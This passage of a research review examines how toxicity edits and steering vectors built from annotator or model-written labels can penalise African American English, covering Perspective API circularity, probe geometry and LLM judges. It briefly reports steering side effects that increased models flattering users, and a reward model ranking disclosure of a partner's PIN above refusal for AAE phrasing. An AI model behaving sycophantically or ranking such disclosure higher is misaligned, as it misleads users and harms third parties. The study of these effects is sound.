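Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. In their most thoroughly tested method, they scored a large collection of web pages with Perspective API, removed every page above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22% of the pages.

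The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68) and had the largest increase of any ethnic group. AAE tweets started with a higher loss than white-aligned ones (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

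These results show that Perspective's ratings can make a model worse at handling a dialect, but they did so through filtering rather than editing. A filtered model has seen less of the text that Perspective rates as toxic. Welbl and colleagues also ran PPLM, but they report gaps between groups only for filtering methods.

They also used tweets in both dialects as prompts and scored the continuations automatically and with human annotators. The automatic score is the chance that Perspective rates at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. The human score is the average toxicity of 100 continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

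| Model | Prompts | Automatic | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | AAE | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered | White-aligned | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | AAE | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Strictest filter | White-aligned | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated both models' output as more toxic after AAE prompts, while the human annotators found no clear difference. The human averages have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they don't rule out a modest difference.

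Automatic and human toxicity scores both fell as detoxification became stronger, which is good evidence that the methods reduced real toxicity. But when strongly detoxified models still produced continuations with Perspective scores above 0.75, annotators judged most of them harmless. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who lowered the automatic score further would mostly be removing harmless text.

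Welbl and colleagues didn't tell their annotators about dialect. They argue that a language model has no identity, so it can't safely use reclaimed slurs the way members of a group can among themselves. They acknowledge that this would be wrong for some applications. On their view, a model loses nothing of value when it stops writing such words. Xu and colleagues worry more about how well models understand speakers of African American English, who might have to switch to standard English before a model works well for them.

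How much an edit affects the model's understanding depends on where it acts. Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction from the last hidden state, which the model uses only to choose the next word, so the model can process a prompt in AAE exactly as before. *Model Surgery* changes weights throughout the network, which also affects how the model processes the prompt. Such an edit could make the model worse at understanding AAE, even when the user wants an answer in standard English.

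### Why a linear edit removes more than toxicity

For a last-layer edit, we can calculate which text becomes harder to predict. Subtracting $\alpha w$ lowers each word's score by $\alpha\,(e \cdot w)$, where $e$ is the word's vector. If the actual next word is $y$ and the unedited model gives each word $v$ the probability $p(v)$, then for small $\alpha$ the loss changes by about

$$\alpha\Big(e_y \cdot w - \sum_v p(v)\; e_v \cdot w\Big)$$

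The first term measures how far the actual word lies in the toxic direction, and the second is the average of that measure over the words the model predicted. When the model predicts a kind of text well, the two terms cancel on average and a weak edit barely worsens its predictions. They don't cancel when words the probe penalizes appear more often than the model predicts. The edit may therefore worsen predictions for speakers of AAE if the model predicts their dialect badly and the probe has learned from the labels to penalize common AAE words.

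Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If each unit of $\alpha$ raises the average loss by a fixed amount more in one dialect than in another, the ratio of their perplexities therefore grows exponentially with $\alpha$, as long as the approximation holds. This could explain why the gap in Xu and colleagues' experiments widened so quickly, although GeDi works differently from a last-layer edit.

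Better labels wouldn't necessarily keep dialect out of the probe. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap, can use a correlated feature even when that feature doesn't improve its accuracy. A logistic probe approaches the max-margin solution if the classes are perfectly separable and training continues indefinitely.

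An invented example shows how this happens. Each text has two numbers, a hostility score that is negative for friendly texts and a dialect score that is 1 for AAE and −1 for white-aligned English.

| Text | Hostility | Dialect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly hostile, AAE | 1 | 1 | Toxic |
| Very hostile, white-aligned | 3 | −1 | Toxic |
| Mildly friendly, white-aligned | −1 | −1 | Not toxic |
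| Very friendly, AAE | −3 | 1 | Not toxic |

All four labels are correct, hostility alone predicts them perfectly, and AAE is equally common in both classes. A classifier that uses only hostility leaves a distance of 1 between its boundary and the nearest texts. The max-margin classifier has the direction $(1, 1)$, which increases this distance to 1.41. The mildly hostile and mildly friendly texts are the hardest to separate, and because they differ in dialect, dialect helps separate them. An edit along this direction pushes against AAE as much as against hostility.

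The difference of means avoids the problem here. The toxic texts average $(2, 0)$ and the others $(-2, 0)$, so the difference contains only hostility. A logistic probe with zero initial weights first moves in that direction and then drifts toward $(1, 1)$, so longer training makes the edit worse for AAE speakers. In other data, it is the difference of means that picks up dialect, as in the earlier example of two groups of annotators.

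Repeated null-space projection makes the problem worse. Removing the component along $(1, 1)$ moves the very hostile text from $(3, -1)$ to $(2, -2)$ and the very friendly one to $(-2, 2)$. Hostility and dialect are now mixed, and a new classifier can still separate these two texts. Removing that classifier's direction too moves all four texts to $(0, 0)$, which leaves no information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that the first projection damages the other features in a way that later rounds can't repair, and that enough rounds can destroy the whole representation.

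In their experiments, which covered sentiment, inference between sentences and two other tasks but not toxicity detection, projection removed more useful information as the unwanted concept became more closely correlated with the main task, until the main classifier did no better than guessing. Probes for toxicity typically misclassify about a tenth of comments, so the classes aren't perfectly separable and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The theorem shows that clean labels don't guarantee a clean direction, but it can't predict how much dialect a given toxicity probe contains.

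Even someone who knew the exact toxic direction would face another problem if they wanted complete erasure. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, illustrate it with an invented language that has only two verb forms, the plural "walk" (30% of uses) and the singular "goes" (70%). Suppose one axis of the hidden state records whether the verb is singular or plural, and another records which verb it is. Erasing the first axis should remove grammatical number. But anyone who knows that the verb is "go" also knows that it is singular, so the second axis still contains

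$$-0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

which is all the information there was about number. The only way to bring this to zero is to erase the second axis too, and then nothing is left.

If dialect or an identity word helps a linear classifier predict the toxicity label, LEACE must weaken that feature too to keep its guarantee. Meeting a stricter test of erasure means removing more correlated information. The correlation in real comments is much weaker than in the two-verb language, so the loss would be partial. Guerner and colleagues also found that LEACE worked well on real English verbs. A single dimension held a large share of the information about grammatical number, and removing it left most other information intact. English verbs are a favourable case because most of them appear in both the singular and the plural.

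In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of an unwanted feature in a steering vector. They steered a model toward ten concepts using two training sets of equal size. The balanced set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the skewed set came from a single topic. For each concept, they subtracted the average of all class means from the concept's own mean, a method closely related to the difference of means.

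The steering vector built from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so topic accounted for about 72% of its squared length. The steering score, which combines the concept's presence with fluency and instruction-following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers removed the topic's direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583, so the vector had already contained the right concept.

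Dialect could enter a toxicity direction in the same way, especially from a dataset like the Davidson collection, where annotators labelled nearly all the AAE tweets toxic. The Jigsaw datasets are less extreme. Even "gay" appears in only 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments, so the word would make up a much smaller part of the vector than the topic did here.

Xenos and colleagues also propose a repair that doesn't require naming the unwanted feature. It keeps only the directions in which the target concept's texts vary more than texts about other concepts do, and it raised the score with the skewed set to 0.543. It might fail for toxicity and dialect, because if AAE is more common in the toxic texts than in the comparison texts, the toxic texts also vary more along the dialect direction, and the method would tend to keep that direction. Removing a known dialect direction avoids this problem,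 but someone first has to decide that dialect shouldn't count as toxicity.

### Dialect bias in newer models

Language models already have biases before anyone edits them. Many developers train their models with a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the language model learns to produce the ones people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on questions with a better and a worse answer, in the original English and in an automatic translation into African American English (AAE). All 17 were less accurate at picking the better answer in the AAE versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average). The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

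Translating questions into AAE also led to unsafe choices. For "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out a PIN. It reversed that ranking for the AAE version, which left out "is" and the possessive ending.

The evidence that reward models score text lower for being in AAE is weaker. All 17 scored the automatic translations lower than the originals, but AAE speakers had rated text from one of the two translation tools as only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5), so awkward writing may have lowered the scores. On pairs of texts by human writers, nine models scored the AAE version significantly higher, six scored it lower and two showed no clear difference. This test was also imperfect, because it consisted mostly of tweets without any question to answer.

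The study by Mire and colleagues has limited implications for toxicity edits. They edited no models, and the reward models they studied learn from people's preferences between answers, which are a different kind of label from Jigsaw's. They do show that a model may have lost some ability in AAE before anyone edits it, so a fair test of an edit has to compare the same model before and after the edit.

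Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, offer such a starting point for six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They paired 17,479 AAE tweets with standard English versions and asked the models to classify the tweets' sentiment. For 13% to 48% of the tweets, depending on the model, the answer changed with the dialect. (These figures leave out tweets for which translation errors might explain the change.)

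They also gave each model the start of a tweet in AAE and had it choose between continuations in AAE and standard English. On the final test set, all six models usually chose standard English. They then computed a dialect direction and added it to the hidden states in the layers most responsible for the preference. The table shows how often the models chose the continuation in the same dialect as the start.

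| Model | After AAE, unsteered | After AAE, steered | After standard English, unsteered | After standard English, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

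Steering raised the share of African American English (AAE) continuations by 18 to 24 percentage points. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% in five models but by 19.4% in Phi-3. Three members of the research team who are native AAE speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which one was steered. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%.

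The exact size of the original preference is uncertain. In an earlier test on other tweets, Gemma-3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time without steering. The tweets also come from a collection that used a dialect model to identify AAE, and Deas and colleagues documented errors in that model, although the native speakers' judgments provide an independent check.

Wu and colleagues didn't study toxicity, but their result makes the concern about toxicity edits more concrete. Let $u$ be the dialect direction, scaled to length 1, with positive values toward AAE. Subtracting $\alpha w$ moves every hidden state along $u$ by

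$$-\alpha\,(w \cdot u)$$

If $w \cdot u$ is positive, a toxicity edit pushes the model toward standard English, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' steering. They warn that reversing their direction could amplify the bias. Anyone with a toxicity probe and a dialect direction for the same layer of the same model can calculate $w \cdot u$. A large value would be a reason to test the edit on AAE text before using it, though it wouldn't prove that the edit harms AAE speakers, since the effect also depends on the layer and the strength of the edit.

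### Side effects that standard tests miss

Researchers usually check an edited model's general ability and its perplexity on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues' *Model Surgery* reports no test of how well the model handles African American English (AAE), so the small loss of general ability after that edit does not show whether the model became worse at handling the dialect.

Measuring perplexity on a broad sample of web text wouldn't help much in detecting whether an edit made a model worse at African American English (AAE). Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that AAE makes up 0.07% of the documents in their web collection. If an edit quadrupled perplexity on AAE and changed nothing else, perplexity on the whole collection would rise by only about 0.1%. For comparison, Lee and colleagues accepted a rise of nearly 9% on Wikipedia text.

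Measuring perplexity separately for each group is much better, but it can still miss a bias in what the model chooses to write. Suppose a filter rejects nine out of ten texts that mention a certain group, and the model tries again until the filter accepts a text. The probability of any text that mentions the group falls to no less than a tenth of its original value. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most

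$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $n = 50$, this limit is 0.046, so perplexity rises by less than 5% even though the model might mention the group only a tenth as often. A linear edit that made one identity word ten times less likely would also raise perplexity by less than 5% on a 50-token text that contained the word once. DAPI's direction for identity attacks lies close to the names of groups, so DAPI could have largely stopped a model from mentioning those groups while hardly changing its perplexity.

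This silence might even improve scores on some toxicity tests. An edited model's ToxiGen score could fall because the model writes fewer insults about social groups or because it changes the subject. Counting how often the model names each group before and after the edit would help distinguish the two.

Steering can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered harmfulness, bias and hallucination in three models and measured the side effects on 17 datasets. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, while social behaviours such as flattering the user changed much more, by over 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Stable reasoning scores are thus weak evidence that an edit has few side effects. The datasets include tests for stereotypes and for agreement with hateful statements, but none for dialect.

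### Edits and scorers that share the same labels

The toxicity score can hide a bias if the scorer was trained on labels like those behind the edit. Ghimire's results for toxic-bert, which was trained on the Wikipedia contest labels, show how large this effect could be. If an edit changed a model from writing only tweets like the AAE ones in that test to writing only tweets like the white-aligned ones, the measured toxicity would fall by 47%. If all those tweets were harmless, as Ghimire assumed, none of that drop would be a reduction in actual toxicity. Real edits also suppress actual insults, so a smaller share of their measured improvement would be illusory.

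*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or examine Perspective, Jigsaw's scorer, and describes circular uses of it across the whole field. Researchers used Perspective to filter training text in 29 of the papers and to evaluate language models in 61. They also trained classifiers on its scores and then graded the resulting systems with Perspective. A system that reproduces Perspective's errors does well on such a test because the test contains the same errors.

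Hartmann and colleagues support this argument with examples but say they haven't measured how strong the loop is. The human evaluation by Welbl and colleagues suggests that the loop matters most when a model already produces little toxicity. Large reductions in the automatic score corresponded to real reductions in toxicity, but once little toxicity was left, the remaining high scores were mostly errors about harmless text. Comparing two strong edits that both score close to zero may therefore mainly show which one better avoids words that Perspective scores as toxic.

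Perspective also changed over time without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark. Toxicity scores for edits from different years may therefore not be comparable.

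Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these measurements, because Perspective API will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to study how Perspective scored existing texts, but they won't be able to score the output of new edits with it.

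The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, has the same circularity, because its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle contests. Ghimire tested its original version, toxic-bert. Newer open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written definition of harmful content as part of their input, which gives researchers more control but makes the definition depend on the judgment of whoever writes it. For now, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with fixed versions. Human labels remove the circularity only if the new annotators don't repeat the old ones' mistakes, which they may do if they follow similar instructions. Welbl and colleagues' annotators, for example, worked from instructions based on Perspective's.

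### Comparing edits from different annotators

None of these studies isolates the annotators' contribution. Doing so would require changing only the annotators while keeping the comments, model and editing method the same. No published study appears to have derived separate edits from different groups' labels, although the 25,500 comments that Goyal and colleagues had three pools of annotators label would be suitable. A researcher could compute one direction from each pool's labels, edit the same model with each, and compare the results on AAE text and identity mentions.

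Such an experiment would need a control for chance. Each pool gave only five labels per comment, so two random halves of a single pool would also produce somewhat different directions. The angle between two pools' directions would be evidence of a difference between the pools only if it were clearly larger than the angle between directions from random groups of the same size. Even a small difference in direction could matter if it lay along the dialect axis, so the researcher would also have to compare how the edited models behave.

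## Whose judgment is it when a language model writes the labels?

For many recent directions, a developer describes a trait, a language model writes texts with and without it, and often a second model checks them. The direction is still a difference of means, but the labels come from the models and whoever wrote their instructions, rather than from a crowd of annotators. Some researchers still use human labels. For example, *ConVAWG* (2026) steers models toward toxic output with a vector built from Civil Comments.

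### From a trait description to a direction

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are a well-documented case. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait.

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, built such vectors for seven traits, including "impolite". They gave the model five instructions to be impolite, such as "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy", and five to be polite. The model answered 20 questions under both kinds of instruction, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 100. Wu and Henriksson kept only answers that scored at least 50 for both the intended trait and coherence, then computed the difference of means.

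*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) also labels each answer according to the instruction that produced it. The instruction equates impoliteness with bluntness, so someone who values directness might find many of the "impolite" answers courteous. The method does not take that person's judgment into account.

The model that scores the answers, usually called the judge, also affects the direction. Suppose 30% of the impolite answers contain swearing, and the judge keeps 90% of those but only 50% of the rest. Swearing then appears in

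$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 44\%$$

of the remaining impolite answers. If no polite answer contains swearing, the direction's component along swearing grows from 0.30 to 0.44, although nobody has changed the definition of the trait.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) applied the method to 36 writing preferences, such as a formal or sarcastic tone. Models made most of the decisions after the first step.

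| Step | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| Defining the trait | The researchers |
| Writing the questions and contrasting instructions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Writing the answers | The model to be steered (Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B) |
| Keeping or discarding each answer | GPT-4.1-mini, with a cut-off of 50 set by the researchers |
| Choosing the layer and strength of steering | GPT-4.1-mini's scores |
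| Measuring success on similar questions | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Measuring success on emails and summaries | GPT-4o |

So GPT-4.1-mini's idea of each trait shaped the vector, its strength and the first test of whether it worked. Many vectors worked much less well on emails and summaries, but those tests also used a different judge, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the new judge and how much from the new task.

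Subbiah and colleagues report that the method's inventors found a good correlation between the judge's scores and human judgments for "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also found the judge's scores consistent with human judgments. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but a good overall correlation doesn't show how the judge scores texts that people disagree about.

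Different studies can also share the same errors. *Steering at the Source* took its prompts for four traits from the persona-vectors code and wrote those for two more with help from GPT-5. It used GPT-4.1-mini as its judge, as did *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026). In all, four studies from the same year depend on scores from this small model.

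Model-written texts can also bring in unwanted features. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) gives an example from image generation, in which an age direction built from texts contrasting "young woman" with "old man" also changes people's gender. To avoid this, Ekin and Gandelsman told the language model to write balanced pairs and averaged only over the words that express age. A toxicity vector would similarly also change dialect if the model wrote rude answers in one dialect and polite answers in another. The same remedy would work only if someone thought to balance dialect.

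### Whose ratings model annotators match

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual people. Each model labelled texts from four datasets using three prompts, which produced 75,223 labels. The table shows which annotators' labels the models were more likely to match.

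| Dataset | Gender | Race | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality, toxicity of posts | Non-men | Non-White | No college degree |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness of comments | Non-men (GPT-4o mini only) | White | No college degree |
| POPQUORN, politeness of emails | Non-men | White | College degree |
| Wikipedia, toxicity of comments | Men | Not recorded | No significant difference |

Some of the politeness differences weren't significant, and the education results are less certain because the paper codes education inconsistently. The three models mostly favoured the same group within a dataset, but that group changed from one dataset to another. How much people disagreed about a text predicted their agreement with the models far better than any demographic characteristic did. This is partly unavoidable, since one label can't match everyone when people choose different labels.

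Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing groups is not a substantial concern. They put the probability of agreeing with one group rather than another between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The largest gap is about 1.2 to 1 in odds, which is small but similar to several of the gaps between human groups that Kumar and colleagues found in how often people call comments toxic. Brown and colleagues also put all non-White annotators in one category, which can hide opposite differences between them.

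Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, reach a less reassuring conclusion. They had 23 open-weight models rate politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales, and compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the ratings from each group. Their similarity score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lvert P_k - Q_k \rvert$$

where $P_k$ is the model's probability of a rating of $k$ or lower and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's annotators who gave such a rating. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

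Models matched White and college-educated annotators best, and matched men and women about equally well. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089, equivalent to moving 36% of the probability by one point on the scale. For models further trained to follow instructions, the gap was 0.047, equivalent to moving 19%.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Two of Occhipinti and colleagues' three tasks come from POPQUORN, where Brown and colleagues also found models closer to White annotators. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) used POPQUORN as well in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, so their similar result for race isn't independent support. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024)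 examined about 220,000 annotations from five offensive-language datasets. Race had an inconsistent effect on how well models matched annotators, and text difficulty and annotator sensitivity mattered more. The lean toward White annotators is therefore well supported for POPQUORN but not for offensive language in general.

The errors can be larger for age, which Brown and colleagues didn't test. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) compared GPT-5.2's offensiveness ratings with the average ratings of different age groups in POPQUORN. The model's ratings differed from the group average by 14 percentage points for people aged 18 to 34 and by 28 for those aged 50 or over.

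Telling the model whose view to represent does not reliably solve the problem. In the same study, adding a demographic profile to the prompt left the error for the oldest group at 28 points. Correcting the model's estimates with 200 human ratings, about 26 of them from this group, reduced the error to 5 points. Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic profiles moved models' judgments toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

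Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, had more success with Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. Adding a few well-chosen demographic characteristics to the prompt helped four of five models, though using all eight was never best. For example, Mistral-7B's chance-corrected agreement with annotators rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation. But eight characteristics allow 255 combinations, so the best one will look good partly by chance.

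### Estimating how a group would vote

A developer can also ask the model to predict how a group of people would vote, instead of asking for its own label. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers for 120 comments with the votes of at least 50 people from the relevant group. Such an estimate could serve as a soft label.

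If the true share is 0.44, an estimate from five random votes is typically off by 0.22, so a model with a smaller typical error would be more accurate than five annotators. A model's expected squared error is $\mu^2 + V$, where $\mu$ is its systematic error and $V$ is its random variation. In the experiment, a single model estimate of women's judgments was about as accurate as the votes of three to five women.

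With enough people, human votes eventually give a more accurate estimate than the model, since an estimate from 75 votes is typically off by only 0.06. Asking the same model 75 times reduces $V$, which is already small, but doesn't change $\mu$.

The estimates were also less reliable for some groups. On DICES, errors grew as the researchers defined a group more narrowly and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's judgments of a comment would differ.

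### Models disagree where people do

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared people and models across 14 political-science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models classified 100 texts from each study for concepts such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, but not for toxicity.

On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on texts that divided the researchers. On the first seven tasks, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 7.5% of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25% of the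 time when they were split.

A developer could therefore use disagreement among several models to find texts that need human review. But even on texts the researchers disagreed on, most models usually agreed, so the models' vote shares are a poor substitute for human ones.

Clearer instructions helped people and models. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among themselves (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models came close to that level, though two small models did worse with the longer rules.

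Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer careful human coding on quality alone. Their evidence supports this for people like themselves, doctoral students trained in political science. The 165 crowdworkers they recruited agreed with them much less than the models did. The researchers attribute this to weaker attention, but educated readers and language models may also share a way of reading that other people don't. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions, which could have favoured the models, although the main findings also held for three studies with their original instructions.

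### Reasoning models and split votes

Developers train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training helps models predict how annotators will split. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, with and without a request to reason step by step.

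The table shows the average error in the predicted share of votes when the prompt contained no examples. For the disputed texts, a third to a half of the annotators were in the minority.

| Texts | Chat model, no reasoning | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, random sample | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| Hate speech, disputed | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion, disputed | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
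| Negative emotion, disputed | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion, disputed | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
| Preferred chatbot answer, disputed | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |

In all five rows for disputed texts, reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Reasoning models still beat chat models without reasoning in four of those rows, though this advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included examples. On the random sample of hate speech, reasoning models had the lowest error, so the harm is limited to disputed texts.

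Ni and colleagues also read a sample of the models' reasoning. In 85% of cases, the reasoning models' output focused on the written guideline and treated it as something everyone would apply the same way, while the chat models' output took account of people's different backgrounds. Amin and colleagues found a similar shift from estimating a group's votes toward applying a rule. The DeepSeek models date from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

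### Consistency and its cost

Model labels have advantages over human ones. A model can relabel a whole collection within hours when the developer changes the policy, and it spares people from reading abuse. Its labels follow a written instruction that anyone can inspect, whereas each crowdworker applies their own idea of toxicity. When a project can pay for only three votes per comment, a good model's estimate may be closer to the population's view than those votes are.

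Critics can answer that a consistent annotator isn't necessarily correct. Replacing a noisy crowd with one model removes much of the random error, but that error mostly just weakens an edit. The model's own tendencies enter every label and can change the edit's direction. Some of those tendencies may come from earlier training, for example from reward models that handle African American English poorly.

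Editing a model can also change how it judges text. Wu and Henriksson found that models steered toward "evil" or "impolite" graded school answers more harshly, and that steering one model away from "evil" raised the average grade it gave by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a developer used an edited model to label texts for the next edit, the first edit's effect on the model's judgments would carry over into those labels.

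When people largely agree about a text, or a written rule settles the case, a model's labels are probably good enough and often better than a few human votes. When a text is disputed, a single model's label doesn't show the disagreement, and the developer needs human votes to find out which way the model leans.

### Tracing the source of the labels

Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their instructions and report agreement among people, among models and between the two. Amin and colleagues add that researchers should document which groups the labels cover. For a persona vector, a developer would have to record at least:

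- the definition of the trait, who wrote it, and the full text of the instructions and questions
- the exact version and settings of every model that wrote, filtered or scored texts, because companies update closed models
- every answer, including the discarded ones, with its score and the cut-off
- how the developer chose the layer and strength of the edit, and whether the same judge later evaluated it
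- a random sample labelled by people, with their individual votes and some information about who they were

The discarded answers matter because they show what the judge did not count as an example of the trait. Annotator Policy Models could then help describe how the judge tends to label answers.

Human labels need the same care. *ConVAWG* withholds its toxicity thresholds until its code is released, so readers can't yet tell whether a comment scoring 0.44 counts as toxic.

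Even with a complete record, readers could trace the labels only as far as the judge. Brown and colleagues couldn't determine how much of their result came from the models' safety training, because developers disclose too little about it. By contrast, anyone can open the Civil Comments annotation file and see how each annotator voted.

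## Can an edit be built on a deliberately chosen set of judgments, and whose should they be?

A developer who has every annotator's votes can compute a direction from any subset of them, such as the votes of women or of people who know African American English (AAE), as easily as from the full set. But there is little evidence so far that an edit built this way serves the people whose votes it uses. No choice of annotators is neutral, since even counting them all equally gives most of the influence to whichever group is largest on the crowdsourcing site.

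### The majority or a written policy

There is a good case for majority vote when one model must serve everyone. It gives each annotator one vote, requires no personal information and leaves the fewest annotators outvoted on each text. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) accept that the choice is easy for a developer who only wants to satisfy as many annotators as possible. They object that the annotators may be the wrong people to ask. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, the average panel was 74% White. A group with few members on the panels can be outvoted on every text, including insults aimed at it.

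Majority labels can also contradict one another because different people judge different posts, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. The same phrase can count as hate speech in one post and not in the next, even if every annotator is consistent. Munir and colleagues add that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The claim that the perspective is male is doubtful for toxicity, because women and men rated comments alike in both Kumar and colleagues' data and POPQUORN.

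A written policy gives annotators a rule to apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation, as opposed to descriptive annotation, which records annotators' own views. In the paper's experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson collection as hateful or not. The table reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

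| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not increase agreement among the annotators, who disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their personal feelings. Jigsaw's brief definition of toxicity is probably closer to this short definition than to the detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues call such data an "undesirable middle ground", because the labels neither properly represent people's views nor follow one standard.

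Detailed guidelines let outsiders read the standard and argue with it, and let a project check each label against a rule. But 94% agreement shows only that annotators followed the rule. If the guidelines called a reclaimed slur hateful in every context, annotators might agree almost perfectly, and the resulting edit would push against the word more strongly than one built from a divided crowd's labels. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

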